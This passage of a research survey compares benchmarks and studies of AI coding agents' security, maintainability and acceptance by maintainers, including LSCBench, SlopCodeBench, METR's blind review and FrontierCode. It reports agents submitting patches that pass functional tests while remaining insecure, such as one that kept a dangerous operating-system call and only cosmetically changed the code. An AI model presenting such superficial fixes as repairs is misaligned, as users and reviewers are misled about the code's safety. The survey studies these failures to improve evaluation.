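SusVibes and LSCBench both start from existing projects, whereas in *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) the agent starts with only a prose description and an empty folder. The benchmark has 307 tasks, each with functional and security tests based on the same description. None of ten language models reached a joint rate of 15% in Python, C++ or JavaScript. Of three coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 did best, with 24.3% in Python. The same model reached only 9.5% in another framework, OpenHands.

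In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks named a vulnerability and asked the agent to repair it. Among 1,030 results, the researchers confirmed 170 "silent failures", patches that passed the functional checks but were insecure. The agent had left out a necessary defence in 48.2% of these, written one that an attacker could get around in 21.2%, and introduced a new vulnerability in 30.6%.

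One agent had to repair a program that put text from outside into a command and sent it to the operating system. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

These 170 cases are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur. Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to cover patterns they had seen too rarely, and they used a weak, old model. They also looked for faults with a code scanner and a risk score instead of running attacks. These tools flagged 252 patches, which a researcher then judged by hand, so the count leaves out any fault that neither tool flagged.

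### How much of the gap is built in

For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues required every functional test suite to pass on the vulnerable version of the code, so the suite can't detect the vulnerability. A real project's test suite might include some attacks. Each task also comes from a place where a programmer once made a dangerous mistake, and among the public vulnerabilities, the researchers preferred those with the largest fixes and programs. A joint rate of 25% therefore does not mean that three quarters of all programs that agents write are insecure.

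The experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability. The models might make fewer such mistakes in a program that nobody has written before.

Still, the design left the agents free to write secure programs, which could pass both suites, as the fixed versions did. The selection in SusVibes also reflects what happened in practice, because the vulnerable code that developers had committed passed the projects' own functional tests, an average of 67 for each task.

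DualGauge provides a further check, because its tests did not have to pass on any vulnerable program. Codex with GPT-5.4 passed the functional suite on 46.7% of the Python tasks and the security suite on 50.7%. If the two results were unrelated, it would pass both on

0.467 × 0.507 ≈ 23.7%

of tasks, and it actually passed both on 24.3%. Knowing that a program worked therefore told a tester almost nothing about whether it was secure. Part of the reason is that many functional failures had little to do with the quality of the code. In 14 of 15 that Patir and colleagues inspected, the program had mainly got the form of its output or interface wrong. But 48% of Codex's working programs were insecure, even though nobody had chosen the functional tests to miss the fault. The DualGauge tasks, too, come from collections about security, so this figure is not an average for all software either.

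### What an attack test needs

The other objection is that LSCBench also measures security entirely by running tests, so it shows only that *functional* tests miss these faults. This is right, and developers can add attack tests to their own suites, but writing one requires knowing what to attack and what the program must not allow.

The experts behind LSCBench had access to each vulnerability and its fix, whereas the developers of a new program have neither. Even when existing code is being repaired, a test for the old vulnerability would usually miss a new one, and Bai and colleagues found 52 patches in which the agent had introduced a vulnerability. Fuzzing can find unknown memory errors, but the password in the report caused no crash for a fuzzer to detect.

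Specifying what a program may do can be harder than devising an attack on it. A tester can easily search a report for a password, but only after somebody has decided that the password must not appear there. In another LSCBench task, a server fetches content from addresses that its users supply. Which files it may read for them depends on what the server's owner wants to keep private, and a tester can't learn that from the function. The developers' fix limits the server to one folder, but none of the six agents added such a limit.

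A test that checks only a program's output can also miss a security flaw. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that receive a request for a forbidden file and return the same empty result. One rejects the request at once, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. Only a record of what each program did reveals the difference. DualGauge therefore uses a language model to judge the record. On 307 results that people had labelled, about 9% of the model's passes were wrong, and it failed about 12% of the results that people had passed.

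One of the faults in SusVibes shows up only in the program's timing. An agent wrote a Django password check that returned immediately for certain accounts instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. As with the leaks that Clarkson and Schneider analysed, a tester has to compare several runs to notice the fault.

### Asking for security

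Wu and colleagues did not ask the agents for secure code in the main LSCBench experiment. They repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence to the prompt to request a working implementation with no plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Joint rate without the reminder | Joint rate with it | Change in functional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
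| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

One sentence removed a substantial part of the gap for three of the four models, with almost no drawback. These models could evidently write defences that they had previously left out. But even GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of the tasks. The three models' joint rates rose to about 50% for memory errors, file paths and faults like the importer's, but remained very low for confidential information and forbidden addresses. A general request for security does not specify which data the owner considers confidential.

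More specific advice helped little in SusVibes, where the standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. When Claude 4 Sonnet first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers told it the actual type of weakness, its joint rate was 15.1% and its functional rate was 55.4%. The larger gain in the joint rate is about six of the 186 tasks, so some of it could be chance.

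Writing down the exact requirement can do much more. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write network software, including a program that looks up the addresses of websites. One defence against forged replies is to mix capital and small letters at random in each question and reject any reply that does not repeat them exactly. When asked which security checks such a program needs, 13 of 14 models named this one in at least one of three answers. But the researchers' specification did not require it, and all 42 programs the models wrote lacked it. After the researchers added a paragraph requiring it, the success rate of the attack it guards against fell from 100% to 34%.

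The paragraph had no effect on a different weakness used for comparison, which concerned a limit on how long the program may keep an answer. The original specification already stated this limit, but 24% of the attacks on it succeeded both before and after the change. A written requirement makes a defence more likely but does not guarantee it, so somebody still has to test for the defence.

### Security tests that agents write themselves

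An agent that writes both the code and the attack tests may overlook the same danger in each, as Kimi K3 did with the importer. Patir and colleagues found a similar problem in DualGauge, where nine of ten input-handling faults they inspected involved an incomplete defence. If an agent's tests cover only the cases its defence handles, those tests pass and the agent has no reason to revise the code.

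Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tried to avoid this by having the tests written first. Their system, SecGent, works in four steps:

1. It searches a public catalogue of software weaknesses for the five entries most relevant to the task.
2. A testing agent uses these to write one functional test and one security test, each of which can try several inputs. It does this before any code exists, and nobody changes the tests afterwards.
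3. A coding agent writes the program from the specification and the same five entries, without seeing the tests.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent proposes a repair. The system keeps the repair only if it improves the result of one test without worsening the other.

The last rule addresses a common side effect of security advice. In one task, a function had to store values for a web page's header, including a list of the user's preferred languages. A model given the catalogue entries wrote code that blocked the dangerous characters but also rejected every list with more than one language. The code passed the security tests but failed the functional ones.

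With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent reached a joint rate of 92.1% for function and security on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks. Claude Code reached about 86% with the same model when its instructions stressed security. Feedback from the agent's own tests raised the joint rate by up to 6.7% across the models, mainly by restoring functionality that the first version had lost. Most of the high score must therefore come from the model, the catalogue and the tasks.

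CWEval's tasks are much easier than LSCBench's. Their solutions average ten lines, and each task concerns a weakness from the public catalogue. SecGent's search included the right weakness in its top five entries 89.1% of the time. Al Mamun and Uddin did not test SecGent on whole files or programs. Wu and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, any OpenAI model later than GPT-5.6 Sol or any Google model, so it is unclear how much the newest models would narrow the gap on larger tasks.

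## Maintainability measured by changing the same code again

An attack can expose a security fault in an unchanged program, but poor maintainability causes problems only when somebody has to change the code. The direct way to measure maintainability is therefore to have somebody change the code and record the time, the cost and the result.

Such experiments are expensive, so many researchers compute metrics from the text of the code instead. Others let an agent extend its own program repeatedly, or they give a finished program to someone else to change.

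### Metrics of the code's text

The best-known metric, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function. In ordinary code it is one plus the number of decisions, such as loops and `if`s. The original word function has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3. The obscure version behaves identically but has two loops and one `if`, so its complexity is 4. That difference of one understates how much harder the obscure version is to read, because much of the difficulty comes from its meaningless names.

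Researchers disagree about whether such metrics predict the cost of maintenance. *The impact of software complexity on cost and quality* (2017) pools earlier studies, and in six of seven data sets, more complex classes (units that group related functions) needed more maintenance. But *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes studies in which size was the only useful predictor. Longer code usually contains more decisions, and complexity did not improve the predictions once researchers controlled for size.

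The measure of maintenance can itself be a poor proxy for the work involved. *A Systematic Literature Review of Soft Computing Techniques for Software Maintainability Prediction* (2022) describes an early study by Li and Henry that measured "maintenance effort" as the number of lines changed in each class. This measure leaves out the time spent finding a fault, so a week's search that ends in a one-line correction counts as almost no effort.

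### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend their own code. It contains 36 handwritten programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation.

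The specifications describe only outside behaviour, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches source code:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++.
3. It finds patterns in the structure of the code, whatever names the code uses.
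4. It can select matches by further rules and correct them automatically.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints. An agent that keeps language-specific code in a separate component can add languages more easily.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline in the code. They call the first *structural erosion*, the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

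mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*),

where complexity means cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and two functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 5. The first function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the other two have a mass of 5 × 5 = 25 each. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8.

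If a programmer cut the large function into four pieces with a complexity of about 6 each, erosion would fall to zero. That would be an improvement if each piece did one understandable job, but erosion would also fall to zero if the cuts were made at arbitrary places.

The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

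### Results over the checkpoints

A program passes a checkpoint only if it passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. The best of the 15 agents in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. These results are partly due to the strict rule, since one early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when the tests from earlier checkpoints were left out, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main functions counted.

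Agents also had to infer unusual cases that the specifications did not spell out, so some tests may reject defensible programs, as OpenAI's audits found on other benchmarks. Orlanski and colleagues had at least one other author review each problem and concluded that all were solvable in principle.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a tool for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote a main function with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, which used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, and had never moved them into a shared function.

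Some growth is natural when a program gains features, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 randomly chosen versions from each project's history.

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
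| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The steps are not equivalent, because an agent's step adds a whole set of features to a young program, while a project's step is the interval between two sampled versions of a program that is often mature. No human developers built the same 36 programs, so some of the gap may come from the kind of software. The researchers also based many of their verbosity patterns on agent-written code, which makes agents more likely to score high on verbosity. The erosion formula does not have this bias, and agents scored twice as high on it.

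### Instructions to write clean code

In the standard prompt, the researchers asked only for a program that fully met the specification. In a further experiment, they added instructions against poor style to one prompt and instructions to plan before coding to another.

The style prompt reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex improved too. But the code usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Across the prompts, erosion and verbosity rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, much as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the style prompt scored better at the end than at the start.

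The prompt forbade oversized functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and single-use variables. The metrics measure similar things, so the better scores partly show that the agents followed instructions. If the cleaner code had also been much easier to extend, the agents should have passed more checkpoints, but none did. GPT-5.5 fell from 29 to 18, GPT-5.4 fell from 21 to 18, and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at 22. The experiment shows no sign that the cleaner code helped, though the extra instructions may have hidden a benefit by distracting the agents from the requirements.

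### Differences between models

The research company Snorkel AI lists results for newer models on its *SlopCode Bench* page. The effort setting in this table controls how much computation a model spends on reasoning.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
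| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

These agents passed between 25 and 32 checkpoints, and chance could explain much of that range. Their erosion differed more, from 0.47 to 0.79, which a buyer who looked only at pass rates would miss. At extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average GitHub project but considerably more eroded.

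Erosion can also vary within a single model. With more effort, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the cost quadrupled and the model passed three fewer checkpoints.

### Worse code or harder tasks

If erosion matters, eroded code should be harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by correlating the code's state at one checkpoint with the results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

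| Measure of the existing code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion was almost useless for predicting whether the agent would succeed at the next change and only slightly useful for predicting the cost. The number of lines predicted both better, as in some of the older studies of human code. Changing the threshold or the weight given to length did not make erosion a good predictor. People might still struggle with eroded code that an agent handles easily, but SlopCodeBench did not test this.

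The number of lines may not be the cause either, because programs are longer at late checkpoints, where the tasks also differ. Agents passed the main tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start but only 35.5% at the end. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the state of the code. Agents can also lose track of what a program must do. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), which covers 12 models, even successful repairs left other stated requirements unfinished in 20.9% of cases.

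One possible control is to restart the agent from a correct program. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), with 26 tasks and 227 rounds, compares agents' scores on single rounds that start from a reference solution with their scores when they continue from their own code. Most of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started from the reference solution. But a run on the agent's own code ends at the first failure, which alone can produce such a gap. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten rounds, whatever the state of its code, would complete on average only 59% of them before its first failure, 31 points below its single-round score.

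### The same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, designed a cleaner comparison. They started from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, and turned each task into two:

1. They emptied the functions that the original task concerned, and had an agent write them again.
2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests of the old behaviour and still failed the tests for the original issue.
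3. They gave the same agent the original issue twice, once with the human code and once with its own, and graded both results with the same tests.

Any difference in the second task's difficulty between the two cases therefore comes from the code. The table shows the share of issues that agents resolved on the two largest benchmarks.

| Model | Verified, human code | Verified, own code | Pro, human code | Pro, own code |
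|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.7% | 66.7% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7% | 68.7% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons across the four benchmarks. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded on the human version in 64.3% of these, compared with about half expected by chance. The average loss on agent code was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

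Neither cyclomatic complexity nor any of the three other text metrics for the first-step code, including length, predicted which version would succeed. Differences in how the two versions handled invalid input or errors were a better predictor. When the agent's code differed from the human code in this way, for instance by returning an empty value where the human code stopped with an error, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). But when a language model traced the failures, it linked only about a fifth to these differences.

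These are differences in behaviour that the first set of tests missed. Part of what looks like poor maintainability is therefore a false accept that shows up one task later. The comparison also favours the human code in one respect, because the developers wrote the final tests for a program that contained it. An agent's version that reports errors in a different but reasonable way could fail those tests without being any harder to change.

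### A trial with human developers

In both experiments an agent made the later changes, whereas in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) people made them. In late 2024, volunteers, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application for recipes, one group with AI assistants and the other without. The researchers then randomly assigned each new volunteer one of the finished programs to extend without AI and without having met its author.

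The 75 people who completed this second task took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI help and 173 minutes on code written without it. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either, as measured by CodeHealth, a score based on more than 25 warning signs in the code's text. The first author works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, but the completion times do not depend on that score.

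This is weak evidence that AI help made no difference. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second task but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to estimate the time spent. Only a third of those assigned to the second task handed in a working program, and if bad code made some of the others give up, the completion times would not reflect that.

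The trial does not contradict SlopCodeBench. Its first group added one feature to an existing application, mostly using tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which suggest code for a developer to accept or correct. The agents in SlopCodeBench designed whole programs and extended them up to seven times without human review. A decline that builds up over many changes could be too small to notice after one. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Borg and colleagues timed people, while Orlanski and colleagues measured the code's text and test results. AI-assisted code may be as easy to change as other code when a developer supervises each step, but still deteriorate when nobody does.

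Most evidence from real projects consists of text metrics. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 GitHub projects by He and colleagues, which found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up development but also led to more complex code and more warnings from code-checking tools. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a comparison that found 63% more warning signs in AI-written code than in human code. A trial in which human developers changed agent-written programs over many rounds would test whether these signs matter to them. Patel and colleagues did not include even one such round in their experiment because it would have required recruiting many developers. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study plan on how such problems build up over successive releases, describes the long-term effects as still not well enough understood.

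## What project maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

Maintainers reviewing a proposed change judge more than its behaviour, because the code must also fit the project and somebody will have to change it later. Their reviews can reveal problems that neither tests nor text metrics measure. Reviews are most informative about the code itself when the reviewers don't know who wrote it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which reviewers assessed patches for SWE-bench Verified without knowing who wrote them.

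### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, along with 47 of the human reference patches. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and included GPT-5. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 to look for patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

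Each patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. Maintainers saw different patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient between rounds.

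The maintainers accepted about 68% of the reference patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that good patches could get from these reviewers, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

All reference patches pass the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment. On average, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from two equations. If *t* is the percentage of patches that pass the tests and *m* the percentage that maintainers accept, then

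*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *t* ≈ 57.6 and *m* ≈ 22.7. Out of 100 patches that passed the tests, the maintainers therefore accepted about 39. The adjustment raises this to 58 and leaves 42 that the projects would not merge, which METR describes as roughly half.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. A baseline of 54% would reduce the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 80% would increase it to about 29. In either case, the tests would have accepted many more patches than the maintainers did.

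METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one of the 27 issues METR checked, but METR had not chosen those patches at random. OpenAI's audits found many more overly strict tests. OpenAI explained that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. If the benchmark's tests rejected more good patches than METR found, the true gap is smaller.

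### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: some did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

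Earlier re-grading found that 8% to 20% of passing patches were wrong. If the share is similar here, wrong behaviour would explain at most about half of the 42 rejections per 100 that remain after the adjustment, and the rest would concern the code itself. The comparison is rough because the patches came from different agents.

The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their figures don't show whether the project or the individual reviewer was strict.

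### What the results imply about progress

METR found only weak evidence that maintainer scores improve more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

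METR also converted both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when its work was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

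Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argued that such gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR called this gap roughly sevenfold, which is almost three doublings and would take 8 to 17 months to close at that pace. This assumes that the time horizon measured by the maintainers' standard doubles equally fast, and METR's data is too noisy to show whether it does.

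The conditions of the study favoured the human patches in some ways and the AI patches in others. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work after review. The maintainers may also have recognised code that was already in their project. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that usually run on every pull request, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

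METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The research organisation Epoch AI generated the patches with software that it substantially upgraded in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### An earlier review with no acceptable patches

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a smaller study with larger tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

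METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, knowing that an AI had written the patches. They found that none could be merged as it stood.

| Problem | In 11 patches that failed the tests | In 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lacked adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
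| Errors in formatting, style or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The passing patches had about as many problems as the failing ones, except in core functions. But only four patches passed, so each one changes that group's percentages by 25 points.

In one stdlib task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Its patch passed a thorough set of 26 tests. But the patch used new code to count characters when the library already had a function for that, and it checked the input redundantly. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it acceptable. The average estimate for all four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

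Two differences help explain why the August study found no acceptable patches and the March study found many. The August reviewers counted missing tests and documentation as reasons not to merge, while the March reviewers disregarded missing tests. The August tasks also left more room for mistakes, since the human-written patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in March.

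### What reviewers find in human code

Reviewers of human-written code also comment mostly on things that tests do not measure. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) and Beller and colleagues (2014) both found that most of the problems code review uncovers do not concern the program's visible behaviour.

Their results can't be compared directly with those of METR's March study, because they counted individual findings while METR recorded one main reason for each rejection. If a reviewer finds one bug and five confusing names in a patch, five of the six findings concern readability, but the main reason for rejecting the patch is the bug. So functional failures will make up a larger share of rejections than of comments. A comment also may not lead to a rejection, since an author can often fix a confusing name in a minute.

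### Maintainers' criteria for newer models

The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote down in advance what they would require of a patch, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading software then checks these requirements in several ways:

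| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch's own function names or messages |
| It breaks nothing and follows basic style rules | The project's own build, test and style commands |
| Its new tests are useful | They must fail on the code as it was before the patch |
| It changes no more than necessary | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
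| It is readable and well designed | A language model grades it against a written criterion |

Some requirements are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch's score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

Such criteria can go well beyond behaviour. One blocker arose in a task to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. Another maintainer might have treated this as a minor flaw and merged the patch.

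Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. No patch can score above 100%, so Claude must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Up to 54.5% of its attempts had at least one problem that the maintainers considered serious enough to prevent a merge.

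These results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but they don't replicate METR's study. The tasks are harder, and the developers judged patches using criteria they had written beforehand. Epoch AI rates the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Disagreement between reviewers

METR's 68% baseline shows that review is a noisy standard, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about final corrections. Some of it may also reflect standards that have changed since the original merge.

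The baseline gives a rough idea of how many rejections are due to this noise. METR's adjustment amounts to assuming that maintainers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and no bad ones. On that assumption, 58 of every 100 AI patches that passed the tests would be good, and maintainers would accept 39 of those. They would reject the other 19 along with all 42 bad patches, so about three in ten rejections would be of good patches. A single rejection is weak evidence against a patch, but averages over hundreds of patches can still reveal a difference between groups.

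METR had one maintainer review each patch, so it did not measure how often two maintainers would agree. A second opinion also cannot settle every case. In another stdlib task from the August study, the agent's function returned a list where the developer's returned nothing. The issue did not specify what to return, no test covered it, and METR's reviewer found it unclear which behaviour was right.

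Merged code can also contain faults. Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the merged solutions handled wrongly. The final reference solution differs from the merged one in 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks.

### What changes when reviewers know the author

Without blinding, opinions about AI would add to this noise. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers to rate how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed continuous integration if a person had written it and if an AI had. For refactoring, 146 rated the AI's change lower than the human's and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, 81 rated the AI's change lower and 39 rated it higher. The researchers found no evidence that this difference depended on experience with code review.

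Ordinary rejections of AI-written code are therefore hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some maintainers pointed to failed builds or incorrect fixes, while others said only that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review.

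Still, a maintainer can have good reasons to care who submitted a change, since somebody has to answer questions about the code and repair it later. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers of AI-written code valued a clear statement of who takes responsibility for it. A blind review doesn't consider who is responsible, so it measures the quality of the patch better than it predicts whether a project will accept it.

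### Whether AI reviewers agree with maintainers

Human review is slow and expensive, and METR asked in its August study whether language models could instead judge what tests can't check. If they could do so reliably, trainers could also use their judgements as rewards.

A related task is combining two developers' changes to the same lines of code. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on 292 such combinations. People had approved everything the judge accepted, but it accepted only 64.6% of what people had approved. However, the judge accepted four of five combinations that failed a simple check of the code's structure, so the researchers left that check to ordinary software.

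This judge could compare each result with the developer's own solution, which a reviewer of a new pull request doesn't have. The adjudicator in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a language model that checks how others graded patches, also receives the reference patch and the maintainers' tests. It decides whether a patch is correct, which is a narrower question than whether a project should merge it.

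FrontierCode's AI grader uses the maintainers' written criteria. To test the grading, each task's author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and writes a valid alternative to check that it isn't rejected. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply this figure to false accepts in one place and to all grading errors in another. They based it on an analysis of agents' attempts, which is not the same as comparing the grader's decisions with those of maintainers who review the patches blind.

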